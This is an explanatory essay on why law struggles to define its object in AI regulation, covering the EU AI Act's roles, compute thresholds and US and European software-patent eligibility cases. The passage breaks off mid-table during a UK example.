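# Why the law struggles to define what it regulates in AI

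## What the law has to tell apart

A law about artificial intelligence (AI) has to state what it applies to, which may be a mathematical procedure, a file of numbers, a finished product, a use of that product, or the company that sells it. This choice determines who must comply and what an inspector or a judge will examine. The term "regulable object" here means the thing that a legal rule names and attaches duties or rights to.

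Since the 1960s, patent offices and courts have tried to separate abstract procedures, which cannot be patented, from their practical applications, which can. Software has never fit clearly into either category. Legislators who write AI rules face a related problem, although they mostly assign duties rather than property rights. The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024 and amended in 2026, already regulates more than one kind of thing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) summary says that the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose AI models according to their capabilities. The parts of a single product show why systems and models are different things.

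### A hiring tool and its parts

Suppose a large AI developer trains a language model and lets anyone download it. A smaller firm, the vendor, downloads the model and trains it further on several thousand old job applications, each marked with whether the applicant got the job. The vendor then writes standing instructions ("score each applicant from 1 to 10 against the job description"), adds a filter that removes any mention of religion from the output, and sells the resulting system to an employer. The employer uses it to decide whom to interview.

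An algorithm, such as long division, is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, considered apart from any machine that runs it. The hiring tool depends on at least two algorithms. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a neural network after each batch of examples so that its predictions improve, and a scoring procedure turns an application into a number. A textbook could describe either one. A program is an algorithm written in a language that a computer can execute, so many different programs can implement the same algorithm.

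Most of what the vendor downloaded is a file of weights, the numbers that a neural network acquires in training. A large language model has billions of them. No programmer chose these numbers, and a person who read through the file would learn nothing about hiring. The weights also do nothing without an architecture, which in the strict sense specifies exactly which numbers multiply which inputs, in what order, and through what connections.

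Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, propose calling these two things together the model. They first screened 896 academic papers for a review and separately searched regulations, standards and policy documents. They define a system as one or more models, an interface that takes in inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts.

Under their test, a component belongs to the model if it consists of trained parameters (weights and similar numbers). The vendor's further training, which engineers call fine-tuning, changed the weights and therefore the model. The vendor would also have changed the model if it had left the downloaded weights alone and trained a small add-on file, because the add-on cannot score anybody by itself. The written instructions that the model receives with each application may change the scores a great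 deal, but they belong to the system because no training produced them. A database of job descriptions that the tool consults also belongs to the system. The filter could belong to either, because a list of forbidden words is part of the system, while a small neural network that has learned to spot references to religion has weights of its own. Not everyone sorts the parts this way, and the AI Act defines "general-purpose AI model" without first defining "AI model".

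Deployment means putting a system to a particular use, inside or outside the company that made it. The AI Act bases two of its main legal roles on the distinction between making a system and using it. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as one that develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. In the example, the original developer provides a model, the vendor provides a system, and the employer deploys it.

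A company can move from one of these roles to another. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, an employer that rebrands a high-risk system or substantially modifies it becomes its provider, with a provider's duties. The same applies when a change of purpose makes a system high-risk, so an employer that uses a general chatbot to screen job applicants could also become a provider. How these rules would work in practice was still unsettled in mid-2026. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a European think tank on regulation, describes the EU's AI Office as still developing guidelines on substantial modification and on how responsibility is divided along the supply chain.

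Each part of the hiring tool could serve as the regulable object, and each choice leads to a different party.

| If a rule attaches to | it covers, in the example | and the duty falls first on |
|---|---|---|
| the algorithm | the training and scoring procedures, wherever anyone runs them | everyone who uses the procedure, including people with no interest in hiring |
| the program | the code that trains the model and runs the tool | whoever wrote or distributes the code |
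| the architecture | the design of the network | the original developer |
| the weights | the downloaded file and the vendor's altered copy | whoever holds or passes on a copy |
| the model | weights and architecture together | the original developer, and perhaps the vendor after fine-tuning |
| the system | model, instructions, filter and interface | the vendor |
| the deployment | the screening of actual applicants | the employer |
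| the company | everything a given firm does with AI | that firm, whatever it sells |

The choice matters most when something goes wrong. The tool might mark down applicants with gaps in their employment, and so turn away many women who took time off to raise children. The fault might lie in the old hiring decisions the model learned from, in the vendor's instructions, or in an employer that never looks past the top ten names. A duty on the original model would bind a developer that has never heard of the employer, while a duty on the deployment would bind an employer that probably cannot tell why applicants get the scores they do. Sun and colleagues argue that the distinction between model and system is useful only if it reflects real differences in who can foresee and reduce a risk. That is a sensible standard for the whole table, though in this example no single party can foresee and reduce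 the risk of every possible fault.

### Patents, copyrights and duties

The law can attach three quite different things to the hiring tool.

A patent is a right to exclude. Its owner may stop others from making, using or selling an invention, generally for twenty years from the date of filing, and in return must publish how the invention works. The right holds even against someone who later arrived at the same invention independently. How far it extends depends on the patent's claims. A claim is a sentence that states what the owner may stop others from doing. The vendor might write this one:

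*A method of ranking job applicants, in which a computer receives a written application, calculates a score for it using a neural network trained on past hiring decisions, and displays the applicants in order of score.*

A rival infringes the claim only by carrying out every step in the sentence, so one who ranks applicants without a neural network does not infringe. Patent drafters therefore have a reason to leave words out. Without the references to jobs and hiring, the claim would cover the ranking of any documents by any trained network. With a little more removed, it would come close to a claim on the scoring algorithm itself, which would let one firm charge everybody who does a certain kind of arithmetic. For this reason, examiners and judges ask whether an invention is the kind of thing that can be patented at all, separately from whether it is new. Lawyers call this question patent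 eligibility, and most of the long dispute over software patents is about it.

Copyright protects expression, such as the text of a program, from the moment someone writes it, with no application needed. It forbids copying the expression but does not protect the underlying procedure. A competitor who watches what the hiring tool does and writes new code for the same job has not infringed the vendor's copyright, but may still infringe a patent. Copyright suits program text fairly well but suits weights badly, because no person wrote the numbers, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers them.

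A regulatory duty requires a party to do something, such as test a product before sale, keep records or tell applicants that software has scored them, and an authority can penalise a party that fails to. The duty does not give anyone ownership. The vendor may hold a patent on the ranking method and a copyright in its code while also owing duties as the provider of the system.

People who apply for patents want their technology to fall within the law's definition, while people who face regulatory duties usually want theirs to fall outside it. The same firm therefore gains by describing the hiring tool to a patent office as a concrete machine that achieves a practical result, and to a regulator as clerical help.

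### Categories, numbers and proxies

Few legislators want to put the same duties on every model or every system, so besides naming what they regulate, they need a threshold that determines when a rule applies. The threshold can be a category or a number.

The AI Act regulates hiring tools by category. Its list of high-risk uses, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* page, includes systems "intended to be used for the recruitment or selection of natural persons". The 2026 amendments postponed the duties for these uses until 2 December 2027. On its *Employment* page, the European Commission classifies a tool that scores and ranks candidates as high-risk even if recruiters may override it, because its rankings are a primary input to the decision. A tool that extracts information from CVs into a database for recruiters to search is also a recruitment tool, but the Commission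 treats it as exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. A tool that helps candidates rewrite their own CVs falls outside the category because the candidate, not the employer, controls it.

One model could run all of these products, so an inspector could not tell from the weights alone which category any of them belonged to. Under the Act, a system's category depends on its intended purpose, as described in the provider's own instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

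Numerical thresholds are common outside AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, describes such a threshold as a rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and puts heavier obligations on whoever exceeds it. Its examples include American banks, which face closer supervision once they hold $250 billion in assets. For AI, the report distinguishes four kinds of quantity: facts about the developer, such as its number of employees; the money or computation used to make the model; the model's properties, such as its score on a test of hacking skill; and the model's impact, such as how many people use it.

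Nearly all of these numbers are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what the law cares about. A voting age, for example, stands in for political maturity, because officials can check a date of birth but not maturity itself. In AI law the usual proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which stands in for what the model can do and so for the harm it might cause. Training compute is attractive partly because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas test results come only once the model exists and user numbers only after its release. It also matters whether an outsider can check the figure. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, and as a result compliance was largely absent.

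In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) calls a legal definition over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulation given the law's aim, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that the law should have covered. Schuett connects over-inclusiveness with the principle of proportionality, under which public authorities may not impose more than their purpose requires, and under-inclusiveness with effectiveness. A definition of AI can have both faults. If AI means machines that achieve goals in the world, then a program that plays games is AI, though hardly anyone thinks it needs a regulator. A self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians is exactly what a regulator should worry about, but the same definition excludes it because it fails to achieve its goal.

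Suppose a rule applies whenever a measured quantity *m* reaches a cut-off *T*, and the legislator wants to reduce a risk *r*. The rule is over-inclusive for products with a high *m* and a low *r*, and under-inclusive for products with a low *m* and a high *r*. Raising *T* shrinks the first group and enlarges the second, and lowering *T* does the reverse. Only a quantity that follows *r* more closely can shrink both. Headcount can be a very poor proxy for risk, since a vendor with eight employees might screen a million applicants a year and still count as small. Bommasani and colleagues similarly advise against general measures of company size, because small firms can build influential models and a size rule would also cover large companies in other industries that are only trying out AI.

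According to Schuett, a good definition should avoid both errors and also be precise, understandable, easy to apply with the information people normally have, and flexible enough to outlast changes in technology. These requirements conflict with each other. Schuett judges the existing definitions of AI to be flexible, since some have lasted for decades, but also highly vague, and the two qualities are probably connected. The word "intelligent" has remained in use through many generations of machines because it specifies so little. A figure for training compute is much more precise, but it soon goes out of date.

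### Where the views part

One disagreement is about whether there is a stable line between an idea and its application in computing. Some think there is no natural one, because a machine can run any procedure that can be stated exactly. On this view, a scoring algorithm and a hiring tool that uses it differ only in how much detail someone has written down. Others think courts can find a boundary by asking whether software solves a technical problem. A third group thinks it is a mistake to look for a single boundary, because patent, copyright and safety law have different purposes and can each define software to suit their own.

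People who agree on that may still disagree about what AI rules should apply to. A rule on the model takes effect before anyone has built a hiring tool or anything else on it, and binds a small number of developers. A rule on the system in use takes effect where applicants are selected or rejected for interviews, but it has to reach a very large number of vendors and employers. Some would regulate the company as a whole, or penalise the harm itself, treating an unfair rejection the same whether it came from a neural network or a human recruiter.

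Companies can game a legal line by changing a product or its description to land on the better side while keeping what the line was meant to catch. The vendor could rewrite its brochure to say that the tool "organises" applications, while still letting recruiters sort them by a column headed "relevance". If the law classified tools by training compute, the vendor could look for a model just under the limit that scores applicants equally well. If the vendor instead removes the scoring and sells a searchable archive, it also escapes the high-risk category, but this isn't gaming because it has given up the ranking that put the tool there.

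## The view that computing has no line between an idea and its application

In most kinds of engineering, people can tell a discovery from its application. In 1923, for example, the US Supreme Court upheld a patent on a papermaking machine that used gravity to improve the flow of pulp, although nobody could have patented gravity itself. Computing seems to lack this distinction, because a person who has worked out an exact procedure has already done most of the work of getting a computer to carry it out.

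People who hold this view therefore expect erratic results from any rule that treats an algorithm differently from an invention built on it. For example, older electronic filters use physical components to remove unwanted frequencies from a signal, while digital filters use arithmetic. IPWatchdog's *Executable mathematics renders inventions physical! Welcome to the digital age* (2016) argues that a digital filter is as real as any other, even though it is essentially a computer doing calculations.

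The main evidence for the view comes from American patent cases. Section 101 of the US Patent Act allows patents on any new and useful process, machine, manufacture or composition of matter. Courts have added three exceptions: laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas. In most of the software cases, courts must decide whether a set of steps is a patentable "process" or an abstract idea.

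### A patent on converting 53

The US Supreme Court case *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972) concerned a patent application by Benson and Tabbot, of Bell Laboratories, for a method of converting binary-coded decimal numbers into pure binary. Both forms use only ones and zeros. Binary-coded decimal writes each decimal digit separately, in four places. The 5 in 53 becomes 0101 and the 3 becomes 0011, so 53 is 0101 0011. In pure binary, the places from right to left are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on, so 53 is 110101 (32 + 16 + 4 + 1).

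Their method depends on what a 1 in the left-hand group stands for. A 1 in the fifth place from the right means 16 in pure binary but 10 in the coded form. Since 10 is 8 + 2, a machine can erase that 1 and add 1 to both the fourth and second places. A coded 1 in the seventh place means 40, which is 32 + 8, so the machine erases it and adds 1 to both the sixth and fourth places.

| Operation | Contents |
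|---|---|
| Start with 53 in coded form | 0101 0011 |
| Erase the 1 in the fifth place, add 1s to the fourth and second | 0100 1101 |
| Erase the 1 in the seventh place, add 1s to the sixth and fourth | 0011 0101 |

The last line is 110101 without its leading zeros. Claim 8, one of the two disputed claims, described these operations as shifts and additions in a register, a row of storage cells whose contents a computer can move left or right. Claim 13 described the same arithmetic without naming any equipment.

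A patent on those steps would have covered them wherever a computer ran them and for whatever purpose. The Supreme Court's examples included running a train, checking drivers' licences and searching law books for precedents. Read literally, claim 13 also covered a clerk carrying out the steps with a pencil. The patent would not have covered conversions that used different steps, such as multiplying five by ten and adding three in the ordinary way.

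All six justices who took part rejected both claims. They reasoned that the procedure had no substantial practical use except on a digital computer, so a patent on that use would "wholly pre-empt" the formula and would in practice be a patent on the algorithm itself. To pre-empt an idea here means to stop everyone else from using it. The Court said it was not ruling out patents on every program, and that if the law ought to cover such programs, Congress should decide how.

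This reasoning fits the view that computing has no line between an idea and its application. Benson and Tabbot's idea could be applied in a computer, but the justices didn't count that as an application because the idea had no other use.

### An alarm limit and a rubber press

In the US Supreme Court's *Parker v. Flook* (1978), the applicant had a much narrower use in mind. Refineries that convert hydrocarbons with a catalyst monitor temperature, pressure and flow, and an alarm may sound when a reading passes a set limit. A fixed limit works badly while the plant is starting up and conditions are changing. Dale Flook's method measured the current reading, calculated a new limit and replaced the old limit with it. The only new part was the formula:

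*B₁ = B₀(1 − F) + PVL × F*

*B₀* is the old base value, *PVL* is the current reading, and *F* is a weight between 0 and 1 that the operator chooses. The new alarm limit is the new base value, *B₁*, plus a fixed safety margin, *K*. In the Court's worked example, the normal temperature is 400 degrees, the margin is 50, the weight is 0.8 and the current reading is 425. The new base is (0.2 × 400) + (0.8 × 425) = 420, so the alarm limit rises from 450 to 470.

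Flook pointed out that anyone outside the refining and petrochemical industries could still use the formula. The justices agreed that he was not trying to claim every use of it, but ruled against him by six votes to three. The majority considered adjusting the alarm afterwards to be conventional "post-solution activity", and said a competent drafter could add some such step to almost any formula. In their view, adding to a patent application that surveyors could use the Pythagorean theorem would not make the theorem patentable. The majority therefore treated the formula as if everyone already knew it and looked for something inventive in the rest of the method. They found nothing, since refineries already used alarms, computers and adjustable limits.

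Justice Stewart's dissent objected that the majority had confused eligibility with novelty and obviousness, which other sections of the Act cover. He thought thousands of valid patents contained some step that nobody could have patented by itself.

Three years later the same nine justices decided the US Supreme Court's *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981). Diehr and Lutton had applied for a patent on a way of curing synthetic rubber, which means heating it in a mould until it keeps its shape. Manufacturers already knew how to calculate the right time from the Arrhenius equation:

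*ln v = CZ + x*

Here *v* is the total curing time, *Z* is the temperature of the mould, *C* is a constant for the batch of rubber and *x* is a constant for the shape of the mould. According to the applicants, nobody knew the temperature inside the press accurately, because it cooled by an unpredictable amount each time workers opened the press to load it. Manufacturers therefore estimated the curing time, and some of the rubber came out overcured or undercured. In the new process, a sensor measured the temperature constantly and a computer kept recalculating *v*. When the time since the press closed equalled the latest value of *v*, the computer signalled a device to open it.

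The Court held by five votes to four that this was eligible for a patent. The majority said that judges must consider a claim as a whole and may not split it into old and new parts and ignore the old ones. Read this way, the claim described an industrial process that changed raw rubber into a different state, and patents had protected such processes since the nineteenth century. The applicants wanted to stop others from combining the equation with the rest of the process, but not from using it in other ways.

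Justice Stevens, who had written the opinion in *Flook*, called the two inventions strikingly similar. Each measured something repeatedly, put the reading into a formula, and used the answer to control an industrial process. Flook's formula was new, while Diehr's was a textbook equation, a difference one would expect to help Flook if it mattered. Stevens's dissent also reproduced two commentators' rewrite of Diehr's claim in Flook's format, as an improved method of calculating the curing time that ended with a signal from the computer. They concluded that even the lower court that had ruled for Diehr would probably have rejected that version.

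The majority answered that Flook's application gave only a formula for a number. It did not explain how to choose the margin or the weight, or how the chemistry or the alarm worked, whereas Diehr's claim covered the process from loading the rubber to removing the finished article. The claims really did differ, since Flook's ended with a changed number and Diehr's with a moulded product. But that is a difference in what the two applicants wrote down, and much less clearly in what they had discovered. Justices White and Powell joined both majorities, and if either had voted with Stevens in 1981, Diehr would have lost.

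### From new machines to abstract ideas

Congress created a specialised patent appeals court, the Federal Circuit, in 1982, and for some years the court accepted software patents much more readily. *In re Alappat* (1994) concerned an oscilloscope, which displays an electrical signal as a line on a screen. The invention calculated how brightly to light each dot so that the line looked smooth. The judges held that a general-purpose computer becomes, in effect, a new machine when someone programs it to perform particular functions. An earlier patent court had said much the same in 1969. By that reasoning, a computer running almost any program counts as a new machine, seemingly including one running Benson's conversion.

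*State Street Bank v. Signature Financial Group* (1998) went further. Signature's patent covered a computer system that calculated each mutual fund's share of a pool of investments every day. The system neither transformed a physical material nor improved an instrument's display, but the Federal Circuit still found it eligible for a patent because it produced "a useful, concrete and tangible result", namely a share price. In *The Rise of the Information Processing Patent* (2008), Ben Klemens estimated that software, business methods and similar designs had come to account for about one in six patents granted by the US office.

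In 2008 the Federal Circuit changed direction and rejected Bernard Bilski and Rand Warsaw's application to patent a method of hedging. In their method, an intermediary sells a commodity such as coal at a fixed price to one group and buys it at a fixed price from another, so that the risks cancel. The court held that a process can be patented only if it is tied to a particular machine or transforms a particular article into a different state or thing. Two years later, in *Bilski v. Kappos*, the Supreme Court agreed that hedging was an abstract idea but held that this test was a useful clue that could not decide every case.

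*Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014) supplied the test that courts have used since. Alice's patents dealt with the danger that one side of a financial trade pays and the other does not. A computer kept a shadow record of each party's account, allowed only the trades that the records could cover, and at the end of the day told the real banks which payments to make. The justices applied two steps, which they took from a 2012 case about medical dosing, *Mayo v. Prometheus*:

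1. Decide whether the claim is directed to a law of nature, a natural phenomenon or an abstract idea. If it is not, the exceptions do not apply.
2. If it is, consider the elements of the claim, both individually and as an ordered combination, and look for an "inventive concept". This means an element or combination that makes the patent, in practice, "significantly more" than a patent on the excluded idea itself.

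Alice's patent claims failed both parts of the test. Settling a trade through an intermediary was an old commercial practice, and carrying it out on an ordinary computer added nothing inventive. The justices were unanimous, but they declined to say exactly what makes an idea abstract.

Legal scholars disagree about which earlier case *Alice* follows. Durham (2014), in *Two Models of Unpatentable Subject Matter*, distinguishes a "binary" approach, under which any useful application of an idea is eligible, from a "penumbral" one, under which an invention that too closely resembles an excluded idea is ineligible unless the applicant adds enough ingenuity. Durham places *Diehr* with the first approach and *Alice* with the second, and objects, as Stewart did about *Flook* in 1978, that the second brings a test of obviousness into a question that should not involve one. Brad Sherman's *Fabian Patents*,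 a history of how patent law has dealt with software, describes the Supreme Court as having kept to *Diehr*'s whole-claim approach since 1981. The wording of *Alice* gives both readings some support, because it requires judges to look at the combination of elements and also to find something inventive in it.

### A wrong decision or broken concepts

In 1986 the patent scholar Donald Chisum argued that the trouble came from one bad judgment. In a passage that Klemens quotes, he wrote that an algorithm "is very much a construction of the human mind" and that nobody could find one in nature. He therefore saw no reason to classify it with gravity, and considered a new and useful algorithm to be a new and useful process.

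Chisum (2011), in *Patenting Intangible Methods*, again criticized *Benson*, calling it "a failure". Much of the essay traces the opinion's phrases to their sources. The rule that an idea of itself is not patentable came from an 1874 case about a pencil with a rubber on the end. The patent in that case failed because the product was not new, and the same passage said that an inventor could patent a new device that put an idea to use. Chisum also finds the opinion's central reasoning circular. The applicants had asked for a patent on an algorithm, and the justices refused because it would be a patent on an algorithm. On pre-emption, he argues that every patent pre-empts something, since its purpose is to keep others from using the invention.

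This last point is the strongest. A judge cannot use pre-emption to separate good patents from bad ones without knowing how much pre-emption is too much, and the opinion gave no measure. Chisum's remarks about motive are weaker. Justice Douglas, who wrote the opinion, was hostile to patents, and the decision came only a month after the hearing, but neither fact makes the opinion's argument wrong.

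*The Policy Implications of Granting Patent Protection to Computer Software* (Goodman, 1984) had already made the related criticism that the justices wrongly thought of algorithms as mathematical. Its counterexamples include a fifteen-step procedure for safely lifting a hot cup of coffee off its saucer and a flow chart that a lawyer might use to decide whether a promise is enforceable. If these are algorithms, then so is nearly every industrial process, and excluding algorithms from patent protection makes little sense.

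Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence research, replied to Chisum in *The Models Are Broken, The Models Are Broken!* (1986). He thought that confusion would have followed whichever way the justices had decided, because the concepts lawyers use to think about computing do not fit it. He considered several distinctions that lawyers relied on and thought that they failed.

Patent law distinguished mathematical algorithms from other algorithms, but a computer manipulates symbols according to rules regardless of whether they stand for temperatures, words or chess moves. The law also separated mental steps, which nobody can patent, from the steps of a machine. Newell had spent decades building programs that modelled human problem-solving, based on the view that people also think by carrying out procedures on symbols. A recruiter who scores applicants against a written checklist and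 a computer that applies the same checklist may be doing the same thing. A law that excludes the recruiter's steps as thought but admits the computer's as machinery has to base the distinction on something other than the procedure.

Newell offered no replacement for these concepts and expected that building one would be difficult. His disagreement with Chisum therefore goes beyond whether software deserves patents. Chisum would make algorithms eligible under section 101 and rely on the other requirements, especially novelty and non-obviousness, to keep out bad patent applications. That would remove most of the need for a line between idea and application, if examiners can tell which algorithms are new. They could not in the 1960s, when a presidential commission reported (in 1966) that the Patent Office had no system for classifying programs and no files to search, so patenting them would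 amount to mere registration.

Klemens accepts that "algorithm" is a vacuous term if it means any precisely defined procedure, but he concludes that this definition is too broad. It hides the difference between a recipe for solving a quadratic equation and a recipe for making soap, which people can easily see. Klemens would deny a patent to anything that consists of information processing plus a trivial physical step, such as writing the answer to a file, and would allow one where the physical part is a genuine invention. This test gives a workable answer for the soap and the share price, but a less clear one for a rubber press whose physical parts were all familiar and whose only novelty, if Stevens was right, was how a computer timed it.

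### Firms that could not agree on what software was

Sherman's explanation is historical and doesn't depend on bad judging or the nature of computation. Sherman argues that patent law usually borrows its descriptions of new things from the people who make them. Chemists had an agreed way of saying what a compound was, and patent lawyers adopted it. The computer industry of the 1960s and 1970s had no such agreement about software. Firms disagreed about whether it was a tangible product, a service or part of a machine, and they took the argument to the Patent Office and the courts, hoping to win it there.

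The large hardware makers had money at stake. IBM had supplied programs free with its computers before it began selling the programs separately. Chisum recounts that the hardware makers did not want to face patent claims from small software firms, and that IBM, Honeywell and Burroughs all urged the justices to reject Benson's application. According to Sherman, hardware makers favoured the test of whether anything patentable remains once the program is set aside, since in most cases only an ordinary computer remained. Applied Data Research, an independent software company, presented its program as a machine and obtained a patent. In this case and many others, the way a claim was drafted decided what kind of thing it covered.

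Sherman's account also explains why the confusion outlasted those quarrels. In the 1960s and 1970s an applicant had to show a change of kind, typically that a program had turned a general-purpose computer into a specific new machine. During the 1980s courts grouped programs, formulas, algorithms and mental steps into the single category of abstract ideas. But every invention uses some abstract idea, so finding one in a claim could no longer settle whether the claim was patentable. Judges had to ask how much of the idea a patent would keep others from using, which was a question of degree, and they had no standard for measuring it. In 2008 the Federal Circuit asked how to determine whether a claim would pre-empt all uses of a principle.

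If this account is right, the line is missing because nobody drew it when the industry might have, and a better-organised profession could have given judges a definition to apply. The evidence for the first claim is good. IBM sought patents of its own once it was selling personal computers, which suggests that its earlier stand had more to do with business than with the nature of programs. Newell's argument still has some force against the second claim. An industry can agree on a definition for commercial reasons, and judges can apply it consistently, even if it marks no difference in the underlying procedures.

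The change from judging by kind to judging by degree was also less sudden than this summary suggests. Judges were already considering questions of degree before "abstract idea" became the official label. The application in *Benson* failed because it would pre-empt too much, and the one in *Flook* failed because the applicant had added too little to a formula.

### How much of the line is unstable

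Seven famous cases are a poor sample. They reached the higher courts because lawyers could argue either side, and any legal rule would seem hopeless if judged only by such cases. Most applications are clearly eligible or clearly ineligible. A new alloy is eligible even if its inventor used a computer to find it, and a bare equation is not. Klemens observes that the US patent office had never granted a patent on the storyline of a film, although a storyline gives written instructions to actors much as a program does to a machine. Every justice agreed that Bilski and Alice should lose, though in *Bilski* they disagreed about why.

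A distinction can be real even if its boundary is blurred. Nobody can say how many grains of sand make a heap, but one grain is not a heap and a truckload is. The cases show that judges have not found a stable rule for what falls in between, but converting 53 to binary and curing rubber may still be different kinds of thing.

This reply does not account for how many applications fall in the middle. The patent office's *Adjusting to Alice* (2020) measured part of that group. In the technologies that the Alice decision affected most, the chance that an examiner's first response would reject an application as ineligible rose by 31% within eighteen months. The office gave examiners new instructions in January 2019, and a year later that chance had fallen by 25% and the variation among examiners in these decisions had fallen by 44%. Congress had not changed section 101. Clear instructions made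 examiners more consistent, which counts against the claim that no usable line can exist. But rewriting the instructions also changed the outcome for many applications, as one would expect if the line's position were a matter of policy.

### Machine learning and the current American rules

Recent cases have extended the dispute to the training of neural networks. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox Corp.* (April 2025), the Federal Circuit considered patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which programmes television stations in different regions should broadcast. Recentive did not claim to have invented a new kind of machine learning, but argued that nobody had applied the technique to these tasks before and that its models improved as they received new data. The judges replied that such models ordinarily learn from new data, and that applying a known method in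 a new field does not make it eligible for a patent. They held that a patent covers an abstract idea if it only applies generic machine learning to a new kind of data, without disclosing an improvement to the models.

The hiring vendor's claim to rank job applicants with a neural network trained on past decisions would probably fail for the same reason, since only its choice of data is new.

*Ex parte Desjardins* reached the opposite result in September 2025. The applicants, from Google DeepMind, sought to patent a method of training one model on a series of tasks. Networks often lose an earlier skill when they learn a later one, because training overwrites the weights the earlier skill depended on. The method estimates how important each weight was to the first task and discourages changes to the important ones during training on the second. A panel of the patent office's appeal board had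 dismissed this as a mathematical calculation on ordinary computers. A review panel that included the office's director, John Squires, reversed that finding because it found that the invention improved how the model itself worked. It left in place a separate rejection for obviousness, and said that novelty, obviousness and adequate disclosure were the proper tools for limiting such patents. Chisum had argued in 1986 for limiting patents in much the same way.

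Together, the two decisions draw the line between improving a model and merely using one. Examiners can apply that distinction to many applications without much trouble. But it fits badly with *Flook*, where the majority held that a better method of calculation was ineligible even when the applicant tied it to a specific use. Desjardins's method is, on its face, a better way of calculating weights. The panel relied instead on *Enfish v. Microsoft* (2016), in which the Federal Circuit found a new database structure eligible because it improved how the computer worked. Whether a calculation counts as part of how the computer works or as something the computer is calculating depends on how one describes it, and Newell thought distinctions of this kind could not hold.

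The patent office made *Desjardins* binding on its examiners in November 2025 and announced matching changes to their manual the next month. Under the office's 2019 instructions, an examiner asks whether a claim recites a mathematical concept, a mental process or a method of organising human activity. If it does, the examiner asks whether the claim as a whole builds that idea into a practical application. A memorandum of August 2025 had already warned examiners not to label something a mental process if a human mind could not practically perform it. None of this binds the courts, which apply *Alice* themselves, so a company may obtain a patent under the office's approach and have a court invalidate it when the company sues a rival.

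Only Congress or the Supreme Court can remove that mismatch. The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, which Senators Thom Tillis and Chris Coons reintroduced in May 2025, would replace the judge-made exceptions with a list in the statute. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it. Its list bars patents on mathematical formulas that are not part of a claimed invention, mental processes that take place solely in a human mind, and processes that are substantially economic, financial, business, social, cultural or artistic. Processes in the last group could still be patented if nobody could practically carry them out without a machine. A judge would then have to decide whether clerks with ledgers could practically have done what Alice's computer did, and how quickly they would have needed to work.

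## The view that a test of technical effect can draw the line

European patent law also excludes abstract procedures, but its test is whether an invention is technical. Supporters of this test can accept that a computer will run any exact procedure. They think examiners can still look at what software achieves and tell whether it solves an engineering problem or carries out a business scheme or a piece of pure mathematics.

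The European test partly answers Allen Newell's objection that nothing in a procedure itself marks it as mathematical or mental. Under the test, the same formula can support a patent when it controls a machine but not when it sets a price.

### Article 52 and the words "as such"

The European Patent Convention is a 1973 treaty that created the European Patent Office (EPO) and gave its members, including the United Kingdom, common rules on what deserves a patent. Article 52(1) sets four requirements. There must be an invention, and it must be new, involve an inventive step (the European term for non-obviousness) and have an industrial use. Article 52(2) lists things that do not count as inventions, including mathematical methods, business methods, presentations of information and programs for computers. Article 52(3) limits the exclusion to these things "as such".

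The EPO's boards of appeal read those two words leniently, as barring only a claim to a program by itself. A strict reading would bar any invention whose novelty lies in a program. Under the boards' "any hardware" approach, a claim describes an invention if it involves any physical equipment, however ordinary. Tufty the Cat's *A Supreme Court Fudge* (2026), a patent attorney's blog post, remarks that even pen and paper would be enough.

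Nearly every software claim mentions a computer, so this hurdle stops very few. Examiners do most of the filtering when they assess inventive step, using a method from a 2002 case about Comvik, a mobile phone company. Its phone card carried two identities so that a subscriber could separate the cost of work and private calls. NIPC Law's *Emotional Perception AI Ltd v Comptroller in the Supreme Court* (2026), a barrister's note, quotes the rule, now called COMVIK, that when a claim mixes technical and non-technical features, only the features that contribute to its technical character can support an inventive step.

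The board added that the problem to be solved may include a non-technical aim. The examiner imagines a competent engineer who has already been told to bill the two kinds of call separately, and asks whether that engineer would have found the claimed arrangement obvious. The billing idea, however clever, does not help the applicant. Mewburn Ellis' *Emotional Perception vs Inventive Step* explains that this is why the EPO usually rejects a new business method running on well-known equipment.

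In 2021 the EPO's Enlarged Board of Appeal, which settles points of law for the other boards, endorsed this method in decision G 1/19. The application concerned software that simulates how pedestrians move through a building. The Enlarged Board held that a simulation can solve a technical problem if it has a technical effect beyond running on a computer. Relying on the technical principles of whatever is simulated is not enough. The Enlarged Board also distinguished between whether a feature is technical by itself and whether it contributes to a technical solution. A mathematical formula contributes if it works with the rest of the invention to solve a technical problem, but a piece of equipment that has no function in the invention does not.

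This approach would probably have treated *Flook* and *Diehr* more evenly than the American courts did. The equation in *Diehr* is only mathematics on its own, but it contributes to the invention because it determines when a rubber press opens. The formula in *Flook* set an alarm on a chemical plant, so it would probably contribute too, though an examiner might still have found it obvious. The shadow accounts in *Alice* would count as an invention because a computer kept them, but would then fail because settling trades is a business matter rather than a technical one. The number conversion in *Benson* is harder to classify because its only practical use was inside a computer.

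### A gauge that shows part of its dial

The UK's patent office, the UKIPO, began using a version of this method in 2026, and one of its first detailed decisions concerned a gauge for boats. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Charting a New Course for Computer-Implemented Inventions* (2026) explains that the applicant, FLIR Belgium, wanted to avoid wasting screen space on a dial that shows all 360 degrees of wind angle while the reading barely moves. FLIR's gauge shows only one segment, perhaps 0 to 90 degrees when the wind is near 40, and moves to another when the reading crosses a threshold. A built-in delay stops the picture from flickering when the reading hovers near the edge of a segment.

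The examiner first works out what the claim covers, which nobody disputed here. The claim then easily passed the any-hardware test, because it included a vehicle, a display, sensors and a logic device. The examiner next filters out every feature that does not contribute to the claim's technical character. The examiner and the hearing officer, an official who reviews the examiner's objections, applied this filter very differently.

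| Feature of the gauge | Examiner | Hearing officer |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings update the navigation display | kept | kept |
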